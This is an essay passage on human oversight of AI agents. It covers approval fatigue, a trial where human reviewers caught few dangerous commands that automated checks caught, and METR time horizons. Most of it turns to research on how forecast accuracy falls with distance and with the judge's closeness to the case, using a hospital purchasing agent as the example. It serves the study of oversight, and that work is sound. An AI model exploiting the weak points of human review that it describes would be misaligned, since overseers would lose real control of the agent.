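# Matching human overseers to the time horizon of the consequences they judge

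## What overseers of AI agents judge and how their accuracy is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on tools, files, accounts or people. For example, an agent sends an order form, pays the invoice and follows up on the delivery, whereas a chatbot can draft the form and leave a person to send it. Because an agent's mistakes take effect in the world, organisations usually assign it an overseer, a person who approves, rejects, corrects or rates what the agent does or proposes.

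Overseers of AI agents judge what an action will do soon and where a long plan will lead. Research on political forecasters, doctors, financial analysts and grant reviewers suggests that accuracy depends on how far ahead a consequence lies and how close the judge is to the case. If this also holds for overseeing AI agents, an organisation could have people close to the work judge near-term consequences and people further from it judge long-term ones. Testing this idea requires definitions and a case to apply them to.

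### How people oversee an agent

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law require it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems.

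Human overseers judge AI agents in several ways. In the most familiar, the agent pauses before an action and a person approves or rejects it. Monitors watch the agent run and step in to halt or correct it. Batch reviewers examine many finished actions together, often over days or weeks, for patterns that no single action shows, such as a slow loss of accuracy or worse treatment of one group of people. Raters score outputs, and developers train a model on the scores. When a score depends on a guess about consequences, the accuracy of that guess affects what the model learns.

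*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to separate traditions in aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the human supplies training data. The ordinary user of an agent now has all three roles at once, while also trying to get a job done.

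Approving every step made sense when a system produced one output at a time, but agents produce intermediate actions faster than anyone can review them. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users approve prompt after prompt until they stop noticing what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or by assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

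*Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, reports results from a trial Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, since most of what a coding agent proposes is probably harmless. The 13.6% catch rate is stronger evidence, but it covers single commands with near consequences and doesn't measure how well people judge a plan whose results are years away.

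### Task length and forecast horizon

The amount of work behind each approval is also growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks it with the "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

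*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time and finds the task length at which the chance is 50%. This length measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person, which leaves an overseer even less time to follow along.

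*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found the move from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by sight, so the 27-hour figure can't be assumed to apply to an agent that does purchasing.

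METR's time horizon also differs from the forecast horizon, which is the time between a judgement and the moment its outcome becomes known. An agent may do the equivalent of 27 hours of skilled work to repair a program, but the forecast horizon is short because a test will show within minutes whether the repair succeeded. An agent can sign a three-year supply contract in a few seconds, and years may pass before anyone knows whether signing it was wise.

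Long forecast horizons are a problem for AI developers too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. This method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Distant consequences are slow to confirm, so automatic checks, which did much better than people on dangerous commands, will probably help least with questions about them, and overseers will have to rely more on their own judgement.

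### A purchasing agent for a group of hospitals

A hypothetical agent buys supplies for a group of hospitals. It reads stock levels, compares offers, places orders, and occasionally proposes a change in how the group buys. If it places 400 orders a day and a pharmacist spends two minutes checking each one, checking the orders alone takes more than 13 hours.

The near question is whether this week's orders will arrive on time, and its forecast horizon is a few days. The far question is whether the group will have shortages if it accepts the agent's proposal to rely on two suppliers for the next three years in return for lower prices. A shortage in the fourth month would answer the question early, but confirming that the plan caused no shortages would take the full three years.

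Three sorts of people might judge. Ward pharmacists work where the supplies end up and count as close judges. Head-office staff, who manage contracts for the whole group, and outside forecasters, whom the group pays for their opinion, count as distant ones. These labels are a first approximation, because closeness has four parts:

- Access to details means seeing the facts of the case, such as stock counts, delivery notes or contract terms.
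- Familiarity means knowing the people in it.
- A stake means standing to gain or lose by the result.
- A shared field or place means belonging to the same profession or locality, with or without any knowledge of this particular case.

| Judge | Access to details | Familiarity | Stake | Shared field or place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward pharmacist | Shelves and daily use, but not contracts | Drivers and the local depot | Faces patients when a drug runs out | Same profession, same hospital |
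| Head-office buyer | Contracts and suppliers' accounts, but not shelves | Suppliers' sales managers | Answers for the budget | Same organisation, another town |
| Outside forecaster | A written briefing | Nobody | A fee and a reputation | Usually neither |

One person can therefore be close in one way and distant in another. The head-office buyer is far from the ward but has better access to information about the two-supplier plan than the pharmacist, who has never seen the contracts. A retired pharmacist who takes up forecasting has a background in the same field but no stake in the result. A finding that close judges do better, or worse, means little unless one knows which kind of closeness the researchers measured, because access can inform a judgement while a stake biases it, and the same person often has both.

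### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a pharmacist gives a 90% chance that an order will arrive by Friday. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the order arrives, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Averaging over many questions gives the judge's overall score, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for the event and for its absence, which doubles every figure for a yes-or-no question. Some studies still use it, so a reader should check the scale before comparing two of them.)

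A single average hides different skills. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies: of the orders to which a calibrated pharmacist gives 80%, about 80% arrive on time. Resolution is the ability to tell cases apart: a pharmacist with good resolution gives high numbers to the orders that will arrive and low numbers to the ones that will not. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how the two combine. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and

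Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for each group and the share of cases in that group in which the event happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate b, which is the share of all cases in which the event happened. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Uncertainty is b(1 − b).

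Let 100 orders go out, of which 80 arrive on time. The uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Now compare three pharmacists:

- Anna says 80% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, has no resolution at all, and scores 0.16.
- Ben gives 96% to 75 orders, of which 72 arrive, and 32% to the other 25, of which 8 arrive. He is just as well calibrated as Anna, but his resolution is 0.077, and he scores 0.083, about half her figure.
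- Carla sorts the orders exactly as Ben does but says 100% and 0%. She has his resolution and scores 0.11, because her overconfidence costs her 0.027.

Despite her poor calibration, Carla's forecasts would help someone decide which orders to chase, while Anna's would not. A manager who knew Carla's record could also correct her numbers.

Error also divides into bias and noise. Bias leans the same way across many judgements, as when a head-office planner rates every supplier ten points too reliable. Noise is random scatter that no fact about the case explains, as when a pharmacist gives 70% to an order on Monday and 90% to an identical order on Friday. If the true chance of an event is p and the judge says f, the expected Brier score is

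p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term comes from the question, so no judge can reduce it, while the second comes from the judge's errors. Estimates that are always ten points off in the same direction add 0.01 to the score, and so do estimates that scatter ten points either side of the truth, so the score cannot distinguish bias from noise. Detecting noise requires repeated judgements of the same case, by one person or by several.

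Raw Brier scores for near and far questions may differ simply because the events differ in rarity. If 80% of weekly orders arrive on time, a person who knows only that base rate scores 0.16. If 5% of two-supplier plans lead to a serious shortage, someone who knows only that rate scores 0.0475. The second score looks far better, though neither person can tell one case from another. A fair test compares judges on the same questions, or compares each judge with the base rate for the questions they answered.

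### Predicting a consequence and judging its worth

All of these measures apply to predictions, but an overseer's decision to approve or reject a plan also depends on how much the consequence matters.

Suppose the two-supplier plan would save the hospitals $2 million, and the pharmacists and the head office agree that it carries a 12% chance of a serious shortage. The head office estimates that a shortage would cost $10 million, counting emergency purchases and cancelled operations. The plan is then worthwhile if the chance of a shortage is below 20%, so the head office approves it. The pharmacists give more weight to the effects on patients and put the cost at $40 million, which lowers the limit to 5%, so they reject the plan. Because the two groups made the same forecast, they will receive the same Brier score whether or not a shortage occurs.

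Two overseers may also reject the same plan for different reasons, one because they think a shortage is likely and the other because they think the saving doesn't justify even a remote chance of one. A record of yes and no answers cannot distinguish them. An organisation that wants to know how well its overseers foresee consequences has to ask for the probability separately from the verdict, and preferably first, so that the wish to approve or refuse is less likely to influence their estimate.

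Deliveries and shortages will eventually show whose probabilities were better, but not whether avoiding a shortage is worth $10 million or $40 million. Gaube and colleagues count judgements of that kind, particularly about justice and fairness, among an overseer's duties. A person who is not the best forecaster may still have a good claim to make such judgements, as the pharmacists do on behalf of their patients.

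## How accuracy falls as consequences lie further ahead

Forecasts usually get worse as the outcome moves further away, but at a rate that depends on the subject. In one long study, people were better at predicting which countries would build nuclear weapons within 25 years than which borders would change within five. An organisation therefore can't set a single cutoff beyond which its overseers' forecasts stop being useful. It needs to know what makes errors grow and how quickly they have grown on questions like its own.

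### Why error grows

Accuracy falls partly because shocks accumulate. Suppose the price of a drug moves up or down at random by about 2% a month. Someone who predicts next month's price from today's will be off by about 2%. Over 36 months some of the shocks cancel out, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of months, reaching about 12% (2% × √36).

Many quantities tend to return to a usual level instead of drifting freely. If a price moves a fifth of the way back to its usual level each month, the typical forecast error levels off at about 3.3% as forecasts reach further ahead. Once the error has leveled off, knowing today's price no longer helps, so a person who knows only the usual level forecasts as well as one who follows the market daily.

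Causes also interact. A fire at one factory hardly matters to a hospital with a second supplier, unless that supplier buys its ingredients from the same factory or every hospital in the region turns to it in the same week. To foresee a shortage in the third year of a contract, a judge would have to foresee the combination of events that causes it. People react to the plan too. A supplier that knows the hospitals depend on it may raise its prices or serve other customers first.

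Finally, feedback on distant consequences comes too late for the judge to learn from it. A pharmacist who predicts deliveries can learn within days whether she was right, hundreds of times a year. A buyer who signs consecutive three-year contracts sees ten outcomes in a 30-year career. If 5% of such contracts lead to a serious shortage, the buyer has a 60% chance of never seeing one, and may well conclude that there is no risk.

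The expected Brier score of a forecast f is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is the chance of the event given everything anyone could know today. The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures the judge's error. As shocks and interactions accumulate, today's facts become less useful for distinguishing one case from another, so p moves toward the base rate in every case and the first term grows on average. Late feedback enlarges the second term, because judges who never see their errors can't correct f.

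### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best direct evidence comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked students of world politics in 1988 and 1997. Nobody could score all the answers until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups considered 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, most of them countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden. They estimated the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, including a breakaway from Canada and a shift in the border between Russia and Ukraine. They spent about a minute on each country.

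In 1988 the researchers counted participants as specialists on nuclear weapons if they had spent a good part of their careers on the subject. In 1997 the researchers also asked for written work on the topic. The other participants were highly educated generalists. This measures closeness only as membership in a field, because the researchers did not test what anyone knew about a particular country.

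| Subject and horizon | Cases in which the event happened | Brier score from the base rate alone | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
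| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Error grew by about 0.002 for each additional year ahead on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders. Looking twenty years further ahead therefore adds about 0.04 to the error on nuclear weapons and 0.10 on borders. For comparison, always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25.

Part of this growth in error comes from the questions. More borders change in 25 years than in five, so the uncertainty term b(1 − b) also rises, from 0.09 to 0.18. Even after allowing for this by comparing forecasts with the base rate, the border forecasters' advantage shrank from about a third less error at five years to about an eighth less at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists still had half the base rate's error after 25 years. The base rates were hard to beat because the researchers calculated them from the outcomes, which no one could have known in 1988 or 1997.

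Accuracy also falls over longer horizons when measured by AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the base rate. AUC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, reports that the specialists' AUC on nuclear weapons fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

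Averaged over all three horizons, the specialists scored 0.034 on nuclear weapons and the generalists 0.057 (lower is better). Both groups were well calibrated, and the difference came almost entirely from resolution, which was 0.046 for specialists and 0.023 for generalists. For example, the specialists gave North Korea a 72% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years and Saudi Arabia 6%, while the generalists gave them 52% and 14%. Events that specialists rated more than 50% likely failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

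The specialists' lead on nuclear questions grew as forecasts reached further ahead, which counts against the simple idea that people close to a subject should judge only its near future. The border results show that belonging to a field can also give no advantage. Tetlock and colleagues favour the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when causes are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for reasons that differ from one place to the next. Treisman also says that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict in the long run than in the short run.

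Paul Poast gives a related reason in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023). Nuclear programmes are technical, so people who follow them in the news overestimate how easy it is to build a weapon, while an informed outsider can follow a border dispute fairly well.

Drug shortages may include both kinds. If a single factory makes a medicine's active ingredient and no substitute exists, a specialist can list the conditions for a shortage, much as a proliferation expert can list the conditions for building a nuclear bomb. A shortage that starts with a trade dispute or a rival hospital's panic buying looks more like a border change. Nobody has tested whether specialists' accuracy differs between these two kinds of shortage.

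### How much weight the long-range study can bear

The nuclear result rests on forecasts by four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and every positive outcome came from India, Pakistan or North Korea. The researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so the three countries account for five positives among the 42 questions with a 25-year horizon. A forecaster who happened to be right about South Asia and Korea would score well without any general skill at long-range forecasting.

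The answer scale was also coarse. Participants could choose only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and were told to round down if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 0.1. 65% of all answers were zero. Rounding does little harm to a Brier score, since answering 0 when the true chance is 4% worsens it by only 0.0016 on average. But a forecaster could not answer 5%, for example, so the scale erased the differences between remote risks that an overseer of the two-supplier plan has to judge.

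Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance". They wanted subjects on which 5% to 25% of cases would change over 25 years. Hospital supplies change faster than national borders, so error in forecasting them may well grow faster than 0.005 a year.

The comparison between specialists and generalists also rests on a single course of history. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, and the generalists gave it 46%. Iran did not become one, but if it had, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. The specialists looked better because no nuclear war occurred, but a single one would have reversed the ranking.

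### Tournaments and public platforms

Forecasts on faster-moving questions lose accuracy sooner. The Good Judgment Project, also led by Tetlock, ran a forecasting tournament for a research agency of the US intelligence services. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes the tournament's unpublished results. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance. "Superforecasters", whom the project had picked for their accuracy, did much better than chance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were nearly always right.

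Tetlock's generalists had an AUC of 0.89 on questions about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, while the tournament's ordinary participants were near 0.5 at one year. Differences between the questions probably explain more of this gap than differences between the two groups. The tournament asked mostly about events one to six months away and had no reason to include questions as easy as whether Sweden would build a bomb.

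Forecasts improve near the closing date partly because less of the period is left to predict. Suppose a group of hospitals asks in January whether a flood will close its depot by 31 December. By 1 December, a forecaster can look up what happened in eleven of the twelve months. Accuracy would rise through the year even if no one could predict floods any better a month ahead than a year ahead.

Some writers cite Tetlock's earlier work for the claim that expert forecasts fall to chance at five years. Muehlhauser checked the figures in Tetlock's 2005 book and found that accuracy declined toward chance, but by less than he had assumed. The book compared forecasts of one or two years with longer ones, mostly of three to five years.

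Older predictions add little to this record. Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found that most of them were too vague to score or had no stated probability. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". If an overseer writes that a plan "could weaken resilience", whoever checks that judgment in three years will have the same problem.

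Public websites hold many more forecasts, but a simple average of their scores can mislead. On PredictionBook, where hobbyists record predictions about anything they like, about 47,500 forecasts had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.162 for outcomes less than a year away and 0.140 for those more than five years away. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that people there predict the distant future more accurately than the near future. On Metaculus, which has stricter rules for writing and settling questions, the combined forecast of all users was less accurate at longer ranges, scoring 0.151 at under a year and about 0.17 beyond that.

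People ask different questions at different ranges, and the distant ones may be easier. Suppose a pharmacist makes four forecasts:

| Question | Made earlier | Made later |
|---|---|---|
| Will couriers strike this month? | 0.20, four weeks ahead | 0.10, one week ahead |
| Will the regional depot close by the end of next year? | 0.06, two years ahead | 0.03, one year ahead |

On each question, the error is twice as large at the greater distance. Yet the average error is 0.15 for forecasts made weeks ahead and 0.045 for those made years ahead. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It probably explains the PredictionBook figures, because on both websites forecasts of the same question became more accurate as its date approached.

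Overseers who can choose which long-range questions to answer are likely to score misleadingly well on them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites a study of grant-makers whose accuracy hardly varied with how far ahead they forecast. The study's author suspected that staff avoided long-range forecasts about anything that looked unpredictable.

Comparing forecasts of the same outcome from different distances separates the effect of distance from differences between questions. Rethink Priorities did this in 2023 with eight trials of aid programmes, including cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya, which followed participants for between 5 and 20 years. A statistical model predicted each programme's later effect from its earlier results. For instance, it might predict the effect on income after ten years from two years of data, a horizon of eight years, and again from six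 years of data, a horizon of four. Across all the predictions, squared error grew by 0.0026 for each extra year of horizon. Within the same question it grew by only 0.0009, so the mix of questions here had made accuracy seem to fall faster than it did.

Tetlock and colleagues asked about the same list of countries at every horizon, so choosing easier questions for the longer horizons can't explain their results. The remaining complication, already noted, is that more events happen in a longer period.

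### Forecasts too extreme for their distance

Forecasters could allow for knowing less about the distant future by making their forecasts of it more cautious, but economists, at least, don't do this enough. In *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) studied average forecasts by professionals at banks, consultancies and other firms in 89 countries, from as early as 1989. The forecasts covered inflation and growth in national income, investment and consumption, for the current year and up to ten years ahead.

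They asked whether information the forecasters already had could predict their errors. They considered two predictors, the latest revision and the level of the previous forecast. If outcomes tend to fall short after forecasters raise a forecast, they are raising their forecasts too far. If unusually high forecasts tend to prove too high and unusually low ones too low, the forecasts are too extreme.

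| Years ahead | Error linked to the latest revision | Error linked to the previous forecast | Squared error removed by a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.16 | −0.06 | 2.1% |
| 1 | +0.04 | −0.10 | 11.0% |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.13 | 17.8% |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 16.1% |
| 6–10 | −0.21 | −0.44 | 22.4% |

The middle columns are in standard deviations, which measure how much each series usually varies. The −0.44 means that when the previous forecast was one standard deviation above its usual level, the outcome tended to fall 0.44 of a standard deviation short of the forecast. Forecasts were too extreme at every horizon, most of all at the longest. Forecasters revised their forecasts too little in response to news about the current year and too much in response to news about later years.

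One explanation that fits is that people let recent figures shift their estimate of the long-run average. After a month of late deliveries, a hospital buyer might adjust their delivery forecast too little for next week and too much for the third year of a contract.

The last column makes the finding more persuasive. At each survey date, Halperin and Mazlish estimated the pattern from earlier surveys alone, used it to correct the new forecasts, and compared the original and corrected forecasts with what happened. The correction hardly helped for the current year but removed more than a fifth of the squared error at six to ten years. However, they had only the average forecast for each country, which can move too slowly even when every forecaster reacts sensibly to their information, so the figures may not describe any individual forecaster.

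The direction of the error varies with the subject. On PredictionBook and Metaculus, events happened less often than forecasters expected, especially at longer ranges. Tetlock's participants overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years by 6 percentage points but underestimated border changes by 3. Lowering every long-range probability would have improved the nuclear forecasts but worsened the border forecasts. A better correction moves each forecast up or down toward the base rate for its kind of case.

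### Pulling a forecast toward the base rate

How far to move it depends on two quantities. Let v be the true spread between cases, measured as a variance, and s(h) the variance of the judge's error at horizon h. Then

corrected forecast = base rate + w × (forecast − base rate), where w = v/(v + s(h)).

The base rate and the judge's forecast both estimate the same quantity. The base rate has error variance v when used as the estimate for every case, and the judge's forecast has error variance s(h). The best average of the two gives each a weight in inverse proportion to its error variance, which yields the formula. As consequences lie further ahead, s(h) grows, w shrinks and the corrected forecast approaches the base rate. The formula assumes that the judge's errors average out to zero and that both spreads follow a normal distribution, so it is only approximate for probabilities close to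 0 or 1.

Suppose that 10% of the hospitals' orders arrive late on average, and that suppliers' true late rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so v is 16. The head-office buyer expects a new supplier to deliver 18% of its orders late.

- For next month, the buyer's estimates usually miss by 2 points, so s is 4 and w is 16/20 = 0.8. The corrected forecast is 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 16.4%.
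- For the third year of the contract, they usually miss by 6 points, so s is 36 and w is 16/52 = 0.31. The corrected forecast is 10 + 0.31 × 8, or about 12.5%.

In the third year, the buyer's own forecast has an expected squared error of 36. Assuming 10% for every supplier would give 16, and the corrected forecast gives 11. A judge whose forecasts are less accurate than the base rate may therefore still know something useful about the distant future, provided that the forecasts are corrected before anyone relies on them.

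Estimating s(h) is hard because few organisations have scored forecasts from several years back. The aid trials offer a rough starting point. The variance in effects between programmes was 0.054, and error variance grew by 0.0009 a year, which comes to 0.018 after 20 years. The weight is then 0.054/(0.054 + 0.018) = 0.75, so a 20-year forecast would keep three quarters of its distance from the base rate. A three-year forecast would keep 95%.

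These weights are uncertain and probably too generous for human overseers. The 95% interval for yearly growth in error runs from below zero, meaning no loss of accuracy, up to 0.0031, which would cut the 20-year weight to 0.47. Rethink Priorities also assumed no error at a horizon of zero. The forecasts came from a statistical model that predicted averages over many people, whereas an overseer judges a single plan, where individual accidents don't cancel out. Twenty years of data also settle little about longer horizons. The weight falls to 0.1 after 561 years if error keeps growing at a steady rate, but after 68 or 13,276 years under two other assumptions about the curve.

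The combined forecasts on Metaculus were too cautious on average, so moving them further toward the base rate would probably have made them worse. Because some forecasts need no such adjustment, an organisation should estimate w from its own judges' records, separately for each horizon. If it has no record at three years, the weight estimated from its one-year forecasts is a reasonable upper limit for the three-year weight, as long as the true spread between cases is no wider at the longer horizon.

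## What closeness to a case adds to a judgement and what it costs

Closeness to a case gives a judge information, but it often biases the judge. A ward pharmacist may know that a supplier's regular driver is off sick. She may also expect the worst of that supplier because it once left her ward without insulin. Whether she forecasts its deliveries better than a buyer at head office depends on which effect is larger.

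Suppose deliveries take nine days on average, with a standard deviation of three days. The buyer can't tell one delivery from another and predicts nine days every time, so his expected squared error is 3² = 9. The pharmacist knows the drivers and the depot, which would reduce her expected squared error to 4 if her predictions were unbiased. If she adds b days to every prediction, it becomes 4 + b². A bias of one day gives 5, which is still better than the buyer's 9, but a bias of three days gives 13, which is worse.

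The pharmacist, as the close judge, therefore does better than the buyer when the extra variance her information explains exceeds the square of her bias. This assumes that the buyer has no bias and that neither judge adds noise. Her bias is easier to fix than the buyer's lack of information, because a manager can correct a steady bias from her record, but no correction will give the buyer knowledge of drivers he has never met.

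### Analysts who work near the companies they follow

Earnings forecasts are a good test of which analysts have better information, because several analysts predict the same figure and the company soon publishes it. Malloy (2005) found in *The Geography of Equity Analysis* that US analysts based near a company forecast its earnings more accurately than other analysts. Share prices also moved more when nearby analysts revised their forecasts. Both effects were strongest for companies in small cities and remote areas.

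Bae, Stulz and Tan (2005), in *Do Local Analysts Know More?*, made a similar comparison across 32 countries. They collected 20,425 forecasts of annual earnings from 2001 to 2003, by 2,563 analysts who lived in the company's country and 1,920 who did not. They measured each analyst's error against the average error of everyone forecasting the same figure. Local analysts' errors were smaller than foreign analysts' by 7.8% of the average error, or about 8 cents a share if the average error was $1.00. Local analysts did better in 26 of the 32 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 10.

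The advantage seems to come from living in the country. Local analysts who worked for foreign brokerages did as well as those who worked for domestic ones, so a domestic firm's old ties with local companies can't explain it. The advantage was also smaller for companies that published more about themselves, and it disappeared in countries where companies did less to smooth their reported earnings. Because an information advantage depends on what others can see, the pharmacists' advantage would probably shrink if the hospital group gave head office a daily count of the stock on every ward.

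Bae and colleagues studied only companies that both local and foreign analysts followed. Foreign analysts probably avoid the companies they understand least, so the true gap between the two groups may be wider than the study found.

Analysts tend to recommend a company's shares too warmly when their own employer has handled its share issues. Malloy also found that this bias was concentrated among distant analysts, while nearby analysts with the same conflict of interest gave unbiased recommendations. Perhaps good information leaves less room for wishful thinking, or perhaps local analysts have more to lose by misleading people who know the company.

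### What local analysts lost in lockdown

A local analyst might forecast more accurately because she understands the local economy or because she meets people who know the company, such as its staff, suppliers and customers. These advantages usually occur together, but Liu, Wang and Ward (2023), in *The Effect of In-Person Interaction on Analysts' Forecast Accuracy*, used the Covid-19 lockdowns to separate them. A lockdown stopped the meetings, but the analyst still lived in the same place and could still make phone calls and read company reports.

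Liu and colleagues gathered 212,343 forecasts of quarterly earnings by 1,871 US analysts, from January 2016 to June 2020. They counted an analyst as local to a company if she worked within 100 km of its headquarters, and a forecast as made in lockdown if either the analyst's state or the company's had a stay-at-home order in force that day. They then compared the gap between local and distant analysts in lockdown with the gap at other times.

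Two features of the comparison rule out simpler explanations. The analysis measures each error against the average for the same company and quarter, so it doesn't matter that earnings in general became harder to predict. It also compares each analyst's nearby companies with her own distant ones. School closures may have disrupted an analyst's work, but they would have harmed her forecasts for both groups.

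Outside lockdown, local analysts' errors were smaller than other analysts' by 0.015, on a scale where the standard deviation is about 0.52. In lockdown, the gap moved against local analysts by 0.064. That shift is well beyond what chance would produce, but the local advantage outside lockdown is uncertain. It passes only a lenient statistical test, and of the three measures of distance that Liu and colleagues tried, it is clear on one, marginal on another and absent on the third.

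Together, the two figures imply that local analysts did worse than distant ones by 0.049 during lockdown. That is a larger fall than the explanation predicts, since losing a source of information should only bring local analysts level with the others. They may have relied on meetings so heavily that they were slow to find substitutes. Their knowledge of the local economy may also have misled them, since knowing how New York's restaurants usually trade was of little use in April 2020. Liu and colleagues assume that such knowledge kept its value in lockdown. If it didn't, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of meeting people.

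They also split the sample by whether companies gave investors guidance about future results. Among companies that gave none, local analysts had an advantage of 0.022, and the gap shifted against them by 0.078. Among companies that did, local analysts had no advantage to begin with, and the shift of 0.053 could have been chance. This fits Bae and colleagues' finding about disclosure, but the two shifts are too similar to show that guidance made the difference.

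Half of these forecasts came within 75 days of the announcement, so the study concerns near consequences. It suggests that an overseer's advantage in judging those may depend on continuing contact with people. If an agent took over the telephone calls to suppliers, the pharmacist could lose the conversations in which she learned that a depot was short of staff. She would then know less, even though she still worked on the same ward and counted as a close judge.

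### Knowledge and favouritism in grant review

Analysts' forecasts measure information well but reveal little about favouritism. Grant review can be used to test both. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of working scientists score grant applications. A reviewer from the applicant's own area may recognise good work more readily, but may also want more money for that area.

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) examined 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the NIH's main research grant. It counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. In the terms used for the hospital judges, this criterion measures a shared field and some familiarity with the applicant's work.

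Measuring the quality of an application was harder, because most applications fail and a grant might itself lead to better research. Applicants for this grant must present substantial early results, which they usually publish whether or not they get the money. Li therefore matched the titles of applications to articles that the same scientist published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She measured quality by the number of citations those articles had received by 2008. Among applications with the same score, funded ones did no better on this measure than unfunded ones, so the grants don't seem to have affected it.

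Li also had to account for reviewers citing good scientists more often. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years and give the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting, and temporary members, who assess one or two. The two groups have similar publication records, but permanent members have more influence. Li compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

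In simplified form, she estimated

chance of funding = a + bQ + cR + d(R × Q),

where Q is the quality of the application and R shows whether the applicant is related to a permanent member. If reviewers favour their own area whatever the quality of the work, related applicants gain the same amount across the board, and c is positive. If reviewers know their own area better, quality makes more difference to a related applicant's chances, and d is positive.

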